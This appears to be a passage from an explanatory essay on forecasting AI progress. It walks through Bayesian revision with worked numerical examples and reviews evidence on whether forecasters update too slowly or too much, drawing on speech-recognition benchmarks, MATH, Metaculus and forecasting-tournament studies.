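Methods can also substitute for data. In *Scaling Laws for Discriminative Speech Recognition Rescoring Models*, Gu, Shivakumar and colleagues (2023) studied a component that re-ranks a speech recogniser's candidate transcripts. A network pre-trained on general text needed fewer speech examples than a new network of the same size. They expressed this advantage as an equivalent amount of speech data, which followed a power law. A forecaster could attribute the gain to methods, because pre-training is a technique, or to data, because the knowledge came from the text.

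New designs may also need a certain scale before they improve results. When Karpathy tried a miniature version of the Vision Transformer, a modern image network, with the computing power of the 1989 system, it performed poorly. If a Transformer later sets a record, both the design and the extra computing power deserve credit.

The Shapley value always produces shares that add up to 100% by splitting such joint effects evenly, which is a convention. The shares don't show how much of the gain would vanish if one input stopped growing. To find that, a forecaster has to remove the input from the calculation while keeping the others. In the Japanese example, removing either the data or the larger network could eliminate nearly all the progress, so the two losses would add up to far more than 100%.

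Often even this is impossible, because developers change several things at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that three out of four measures of general AI progress had sped up compared with a steady trend since 2023. The best description was a jump for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, followed by progress two to three times as fast. Over the same few months, developers gave models more computing power for answering and relied more heavily on training by trial and error, so the timing cannot show which change caused the acceleration. A forecaster can treat the changes as one cause while developers keep expanding them together, but should list separately anything that could run out first, such as the money for more computing power.

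## Deciding how far to revise

Once a forecaster has measured a surprise and listed its likely causes, she can calculate how far to revise with Bayes' rule, which weighs each belief by how well it predicted the evidence. Suppose she is forecasting when machines will transcribe speech in noisy rooms as well as people do. She gives an 80% chance to slow progress, which would put the milestone 15 years away, and a 20% chance to fast progress, which would put it 6 years away. Her average wait is 0.8 × 15 + 0.2 × 6 = 13.2 years.

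Then a laboratory publishes a score that had a 10% chance under slow progress and a 60% chance under fast progress. She multiplies each belief by the chance it gave to the score:

fast: 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

slow: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

Dividing each product by their sum, 0.20, gives a probability of 60% for fast progress and 40% for slow. One score has therefore shortened her average wait by 3.6 years, to 9.6 years.

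The size of the revision depends on the ratio between the two chances, here six to one, and not on how surprising the score was. This score had a 20% chance overall. A score with a 2% chance under both views would have been far more surprising, but it would not have changed her date. A record that merely reflects more training data would not change it either, if her two views differ only over how fast methods improve.

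### Allowing for a faulty result

So far she has taken the score at face value. Suppose she thinks there is a 25% chance that leaked test data or some other fault makes the score an artefact, and that a faulty test would produce a score this good 60% of the time however fast the field was moving. The chance of the score under slow progress is now 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.225, and under fast progress it is still 0.6. Multiplying these by her prior probabilities gives 0.12 for fast and 0.18 for slow, so the probability of fast progress rises to only 40% and the average wait is 11.4 years, a revision half as large as before.

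The possibility of a faulty test halves the revision, rather than reducing it by a quarter, because the good score is evidence of a fault. In this example, faulty tests produce such scores more often than sound ones, so seeing the score raises the chance of an artefact from 25% to 50%. If she later checks the test, she should move to 60% and 9.6 years if it is sound, or return to 20% and 13.2 years if it is faulty. Her current estimate of 11.4 years is halfway between the two because they are equally likely. Either result would move her date by 1.8 years, which shows how much the check is worth.

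Bayes' rule can only divide belief among the possibilities a forecaster has listed. Suppose the score had a 1% chance under fast progress and a 0.1% chance under slow progress. The rule would make her 71% confident in fast progress, even though the score was very unlikely under that view too. If she had reserved 2% for "something I haven't thought of", and the score had a 30% chance in that case, that possibility would now be at 68%. The forecasters who predicted 12.7% on the MATH benchmark for 2022 and saw 50.3% were roughly in this position. If the result was unlikely under every view on her list, she should look for a new one before shifting weight among the old ones.

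### How far one result carries

A result on one test is also evidence about other things, but weaker evidence. Bayes' rule gives a simple way to see how much weaker. Let A be fast progress on the test and B fast progress somewhere else. If the score bears on B only through A, then

change in P(B) = [P(B if A) − P(B if not A)] × change in P(A)

The bracket is 1 if the two always go together and 0 if they are unrelated. In every row of the table, the forecaster starts at 20% and then takes the score above at face value, and the waits are 6 and 15 years. The percentages in the second and third columns are invented, and a real forecaster would have to justify her own.

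| What she is forecasting | Chance of fast progress there, if progress on the test is fast | If progress on the test is slow | After the score | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same test | 100% | 0% | 60% | 9.6 years |
| Harder conditions | 50% | 12.5% | 35% | 11.9 years |
| Practical use | 30% | 17.5% | 25% | 12.8 years |
| AI in general | 24% | 19% | 22% | 13.0 years |

Forecasters can give a new result nearly full weight when predicting later scores on the same test. On Switchboard, the pace of IBM's error reductions before October 2016 predicted the 2017 scores well.

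Progress on a benchmark is weaker evidence about performance in harder conditions. The system that tied with professional transcribers on Switchboard was well behind IBM's best transcriber on the more casual CallHome calls, and distance from the microphone still multiplies error rates. Speech researchers seem to have allowed for this, since their median date for matching the average transcriber was 2030 both before and after the parity announcement. The evidence is stronger when a new system improves on many kinds of recording at once, because the forecaster can then see directly how it performs in the harder conditions.

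Even the people who know the methods best have misjudged the step from tests to practical use. Geoffrey Hinton was one of the founders of deep learning, and he and his students had built the network that won the 2012 ImageNet competition. In the autumn of 2016, at about the time of the Switchboard announcement, he told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He said it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten.

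Hospitals kept training and hiring radiologists. In 2025 American programmes offered about 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology, a record, and many posts for qualified radiologists were vacant. The New York Times reported that May that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016. The clinic also used AI extensively, for tasks such as sharpening images, measuring organs and marking suspicious areas. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly in 2016 and had meant only image analysis. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction, and expected radiologists and AI systems to read most scans together.

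His clarification rightly separates how well a program reads scans from whether hospitals need fewer radiologists. The first is a question about perception, and ImageNet was decent evidence about it. The second also depends on who advises the surgeon, who is liable for a missed tumour, how many more scans doctors order once reading them gets cheaper, and how well the program works on another hospital's machines. ImageNet provided little evidence about any of these. A forecaster who had written separate questions about scores and radiology training places in 2016 could have revised the first forecast a lot and the second only a little.

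For AI in general, the best evidence on whether forecasters connect narrow milestones with human-level AI comes from the 2019 survey. Zhang and colleagues used 782 milestone forecasts from 266 respondents to test whether people who expected human-level AI sooner also expected the milestones sooner, and found no significant link (p = 0.70). By their central estimate, someone who thought human-level AI was twice as far away put the milestones only about 5% further away. The 95% interval runs from about 16% nearer to 31% further, so the data rule out a proportional link but not a moderate one.

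This comparison is between different people at one moment, so it doesn't show how any of them would revise. Two researchers whose dates for human-level AI are 30 years apart might both bring them forward after the same result. Still, the comparison doesn't support moving a date for human-level AI by years because of a record on a speech test. The cause of the record matters too. A gain from a trick for handling echo should affect only forecasts about speech, while one from a recipe that other fields can copy, such as a larger network trained on more data, should count somewhat more in a general forecast.

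### Revisions that keep going the same way

Someone who moves too little after each result will have to move again in the same direction. If she could have seen that coming, she should have moved the whole way at once. Put exactly, her forecast today should equal the average of the forecasts she might hold later, each weighted by its probability:

P(now) = expected value of P(later)

The noisy-room example is consistent with this. Before the score came out, there was a 20% chance that she would see it and lower her forecast to 9.6 years, and an 80% chance that she would not see it, in which case her probability of fast progress would have dropped to 10% and her average wait would have risen to 14.1 years. The weighted average is 0.2 × 9.6 + 0.8 × 14.1 = 13.2 years, her original forecast.

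Economists have a way to test whether forecasters revise too gradually. Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, argued that if a forecast contains all the information available at the time, its revisions should be uncorrelated with earlier revisions. Of 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, 50 found a positive correlation, so these forecasters were usually taking in news gradually. No comparable series of tests exists for machine perception, because the speech researchers' surveys are too few and draw on different people each time.

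A forecast can drift steadily in one direction and still be rational. The AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky roughly treats such drift as a mistake, complaining of people who "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions" when a better reasoner's beliefs would wander at random. Lewis (2023), in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, replies that the rule requires only that the average of the possible later forecasts equal the current one. Most of the possible revisions can point one way, provided the rare ones in the other direction are larger.

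In the noisy-room example, the forecaster has an 80% chance of moving her forecast 0.9 years later and a 20% chance of moving it 3.6 years earlier, so she can be reasonable even though she can predict the likely direction of her next revision. If she faced similar odds four times in a row, she would have a 41% chance of revising later all four times. An observer who counted only the directions of her revisions would wrongly conclude that she was slow to update.

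Forecasts for questions with a deadline drift even more reliably, because the chance of the event happening in time shrinks as the deadline approaches. A forecaster who in 1997 gave a speech milestone a steady 3.4% chance of arriving each year, and later learned only that it had not yet arrived, would have given it a 50% chance of arriving by 2017 when asked in 1997, 38% in 2003, 24% in 2009 and 7% in 2015.

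Lewis argues that the same thing happens without a deadline, whenever a forecaster leans one way and expects to learn more. Someone who thought in January 2022 that Emmanuel Macron had a 60% chance of re-election as French president should have expected the next piece of news to be more likely to favour him than not. If good news would move her to 63% and bad news to 54%, her 60% is consistent only if she thinks good news is twice as likely as bad. Good news still moves her, even though she expected it, because she wasn't certain of getting it. If Macron went on to win, her forecasts would usually have climbed steadily.

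This weakens the accusation but doesn't refute it, because real forecasters can also be slow. Lewis suggests checking calibration over many questions. If a forecaster is too slow, events to which she gives 80% will happen more than 80% of the time, and that gap will be wider for her later forecasts on a question than for her first. This check takes many years with only a few perception milestones, so someone forecasting only speech will rarely have enough resolved questions. A rougher check is whether, over a long record, a forecaster's small revisions in one direction roughly cancel her large ones in the other, as they should.

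Moving before the crowd does is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Lewis imagines a crowd that correctly gives each of ten events a 90% chance, and a rival who gives each 99%. Nine of the events happen. In those nine cases the crowd moves towards the rival as the evidence comes in, which makes the rival look skilled, but the rival's Brier score is worse, at 0.098 compared with the crowd's 0.090.

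The little evidence available from forecasting websites shows less drift than the critics suspect. *Is Metaculus slow to update* examined the public median forecast on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions. A forecast that had risen one day tended to fall slightly the next, probably because of noise, since the effect was strongest on questions with few forecasters. On the questions with the most forecasters, changes tended slightly to continue in the same direction. The estimated correlation was perhaps 0.1, so a rise of five percentage points would predict a further rise of half a point. However, the analysis looked at changes over days, and a crowd could pass this test while still taking years to accept that a field had sped up.

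Before new evidence arrives, a forecaster can check whether she is revising too slowly. In an essay about AI risk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that people often know roughly what the next AI system will be able to do, but are shaken when they meet it because it now seems real. Someone who had thought it through properly would, on average, be no more worried afterward than before. To apply this to benchmarks, a forecaster can write down the score she expects next year, imagine reading it in the news, and ask whether she would change her date for the milestone. If the expected score would move her date by years, she already has reason to make part of that revision.

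### News that never reached the forecast

A large revision can also mean that the forecaster has only just learned of an old result. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the superforecasters, who were generalists, at first gave only a 5% chance to a MATH score above 55% in 2024. Many of them had missed Minerva's 50.3%. Someone who thought the record was still about 7% would have seen 55% as a generous upper limit, but for someone who knew of Minerva, the forecast meant that two more years of work would almost certainly add less than five points. The AI experts' first-round forecasts were much higher, quite possibly just because they had heard of the result in time. By the later round many generalists had caught up, and one cited the earlier failure of forecasts for MATH as a warning not to underestimate progress.

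Most of the generalists' revision between rounds therefore came from catching up on old results, while the experts revised less because they had a better starting point. A dated, one-line note of the current record beside each forecast would distinguish the two cases. It would also have revealed the outdated starting score in the 2025 computer security forecasts.

The 2022 AI Impacts survey contains a cruder example. Asterisk points out that its organisers still asked when AI would play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, although a program called Pluribus had beaten leading professionals in 2019. The median respondent expected this in 2027. Respondents may have assumed that nobody would ask about something already achieved, and so read the question as a harder one. That would not explain their forecasts for the five milestones that Asterisk's judges counted as met by ChatGPT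 about three months after the survey. The median forecasts for those were 4, 5, 5, 9 and 10 years, so respondents had evidently not worked out how close the existing systems were.

Discussion does not always help forecasters catch up with progress. The tournament also asked what the most expensive training run would cost in 2030. A reader of Planned Obsolescence noted that the experts started well above the superforecasters, then lowered their forecast after the two groups debated. Both groups ended at $100 million to $180 million. Outside estimates suggest developers had passed that range by 2025. The experts' first forecast was also too low, but talking to people with good general forecasting records moved them further from the truth.

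### Revisions that reverse

Forecasts that repeatedly jump one way and then back are a sign of revising too far. A single reversal isn't evidence of this, because the second piece of news may contradict the first. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a way to judge a whole record of forecasts without knowing what the right forecasts would have been. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty is p × (1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at certainty. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so revisions should, on average, leave the forecaster more certain.

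In the noisy-room example, the chance of fast progress starts at 20%, where the uncertainty is 0.16. It then rises to 60% (movement 0.4² = 0.16) or falls to 10% (movement 0.1² = 0.01). The average movement is 0.2 × 0.16 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.04. The uncertainty afterwards is 0.24 in the first case and 0.09 in the second, or 0.12 on average, so the average drop in uncertainty is also 0.04.

Suppose another forecaster starts at 20% and goes to 60%, 25%, 55% and back to 20% as four papers appear. Her movement is about 0.5, and she is no surer than when she began. From a start of 20%, the total movement until the question is settled should average 0.16, so someone following Bayes' rule would move at least this much no more than about a third of the time. That is suspicious but far from proof. The same pattern on ten questions would be much stronger evidence.

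By this test, about 3,400 volunteers forecasting 291 world events from 2011 to 2014 moved their forecasts 20% more than the fall in their uncertainty justified. The excess was partly a personal habit. Among people who forecast more often than average, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second. Prices on a large betting exchange during sports matches moved only about 5% too much, and 1% after very small trades were removed. A market seems to average out most of individuals' overreaction, though a match also gives bettors much clearer news than world politics gives forecasters.

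One possible cause of this pattern is giving earlier evidence too little weight. In a simulation by Augenblick and Rabin, a person who discounted her existing beliefs by just 5% moved them 14% too much. A benchmark forecaster makes the same mistake if she neglects the previous ten papers whenever a new one appears.

The method works for probabilities but not directly for dates. A probability can only go from 0% to 100%, so the size of a change has a fixed meaning, while a date can move by any amount. Augenblick and Rabin show that any sequence of average dates, however jumpy, could come from a rational forecaster whose uncertainty is wide enough. The movement in the average date should equal the fall in the forecast's variance (the square of the standard deviation), so judging the movement requires knowing how wide the forecast was.

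According to Asterisk, Metaculus's forecast date for an early form of general AI began at 2055 and fell to 2033 after OpenAI's language model GPT-3 appeared in 2020. It then moved about 15 years later for no clear reason, before dropping below its previous low in the spring of 2022. Google had just published PaLM, a larger language model, and DeepMind had published Gato, a single network that could caption images, play video games and control a robot arm. Asterisk judges that the crowd overreacted to GPT-3 and then reversed most of the change. That is probably right, since nobody has identified any news that justified the move to a later date.

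But squaring the three moves and adding them gives about 1,000, which is the variance of a forecast with a standard deviation of 32 years. A crowd whose median was 35 years away could easily have been that uncertain at the start. The calculation is rough because the published date is a median and the rule applies to averages. The zigzag alone is therefore poor evidence of irrationality, and the medians aren't enough to determine whether the crowd was irrational.

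Some participants defended the 2022 drop in terms close to those Lewis used about Macron. One wrote that PaLM improved about as much as earlier research on scaling had predicted, but that confirming a prediction still removes uncertainty. Another, among the hundred best on the site, thought the crowd had been out of line with the field beforehand. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, said that forecasters often change their minds because they think the question through again, which they tend to do when a striking result has everyone talking. If so, the date of a revision is a bad guide to which result caused it, and forecasters should record whether they revised because of new evidence or new thought.

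Kokotajlo's recent record raises the question of how often to revise. He now works on the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that publishes updates about once a quarter. In an early 2026 update, he moved his date for AI that can take over a leading laboratory's programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. *We need Git for AI Timelines* attributes the 18-month change to four altered inputs to the group's model. It adds that Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview five days later, arguably making some of the new inputs out of date.

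### Small and frequent revisions

In exact arithmetic, a forecaster reaches the same probability whether she revises after each result or all at once. Suppose three independent results are each twice as likely under fast progress as under slow. Revising after each one takes the noisy-room forecaster from 20% to 33%, 50% and then 67%. If she waits until the end of the year and multiplies 2 × 2 × 2, she also reaches 67%, but her forecast is out of date until then.

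People don't do exact arithmetic, so deciding how far to revise requires data. The largest study, *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), used a forecasting tournament about world politics that ran from 2011 to 2015. It covered 515 people who had revised their forecasts on at least ten of 481 questions. The average person made one initial forecast and one revision per question, and moved by 20 percentage points at a time. The researchers measured each person's revision habits on half of the questions and their accuracy on the other half, so a lucky run couldn't by itself produce a link between the two.

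They then split people at the median on both habits. Their Brier scores run from 0 to 2, twice the usual scale, so always answering 50% would score 0.5.

| Habit | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Small, frequent revisions | 0.292 |
| Large, frequent revisions | 0.374 |
| Small, infrequent revisions | 0.394 |
| Large, infrequent revisions | 0.432 |

Making small revisions and revising often seem to help for different reasons. People who made small revisions had better forecasts from the start and so had less to correct. People who revised often were no better at the start, but they read more news, scored higher on open-mindedness and were the most accurate by the end. Some of their advantage comes from the scoring, which carried an old forecast forward every day until the forecaster changed it. Re-entering the same number after another look was associated with slightly worse accuracy, perhaps because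 some people were defending their first guess.

Making small revisions on principle would be a mistake. When Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's forecasts with revisions 30% smaller, accuracy got up to 4% worse. Making revisions 20% to 30% larger improved accuracy, but by only 0.3%. About 65% of people would have done better with larger revisions and 25% with smaller ones. Small revisions mostly result from a good first forecast, so choosing to make them does not improve a poor one.

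About half of the participants were randomly assigned to an hour of training on how to start from base rates (how often similar things have happened before) and how to combine sources. The training did not advise small revisions, but the participants who received it were more accurate and made revisions that were 12% smaller on average. The researchers estimate that the smaller revisions account for 29% of the gain in accuracy, with a wide interval of 9% to 55%.

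These findings and the 20% excess movement, which comes from largely the same tournament, can both be true. The movement test counts every change in a forecast, while the recalculation scored only the last forecast on each question, so people could have moved too much along the way and still ended up moving slightly too little. For example, someone who goes from 50% to 80%, back to 55% and then to 75% on an event that proves nearly certain has changed their forecast too much, but their last forecast is still too low.

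Evidence also suggests that the error depends on the strength of the news. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found that people reacted too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence, both in a controlled experiment and in betting and financial markets. For a forecaster following benchmarks, weak evidence would be a weekly record that beats the last by a twentieth of a point, and strong evidence would be a result like Minerva's. If the pattern holds for her, she should be slower to revise her forecast after the first and willing to revise it further after the second.

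Advice from political forecasting to revise in small steps fits perception least well when progress comes in large jumps. Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not apply where large shifts are common, as in clinical trials, whose data reach the public in a few very informative releases. Benchmark progress can be gradual or sudden. On Switchboard, error fell by about a sixth a year from 2015 to 2017, and small revisions would have kept up. On MATH, the record rose by more than 40 points in one announcement, and a forecaster who revised only gradually would have been wrong for months.

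Forecasters who revise often risk counting the same news twice. If two laboratories set records within a month by adapting the same public model, the second record was likely once the first appeared, whether the field was moving fast or slowly. Suppose the first result is six times as likely under fast progress as under slow, and the second, given the first, is only 1.2 times as likely. The noisy-room forecaster should raise her probability of fast progress from 20% to 60%, and then to 64%. If she gave the second result the same factor of six, she would reach 90%, and her average wait would fall to 6.9 years on little more than one piece of evidence.
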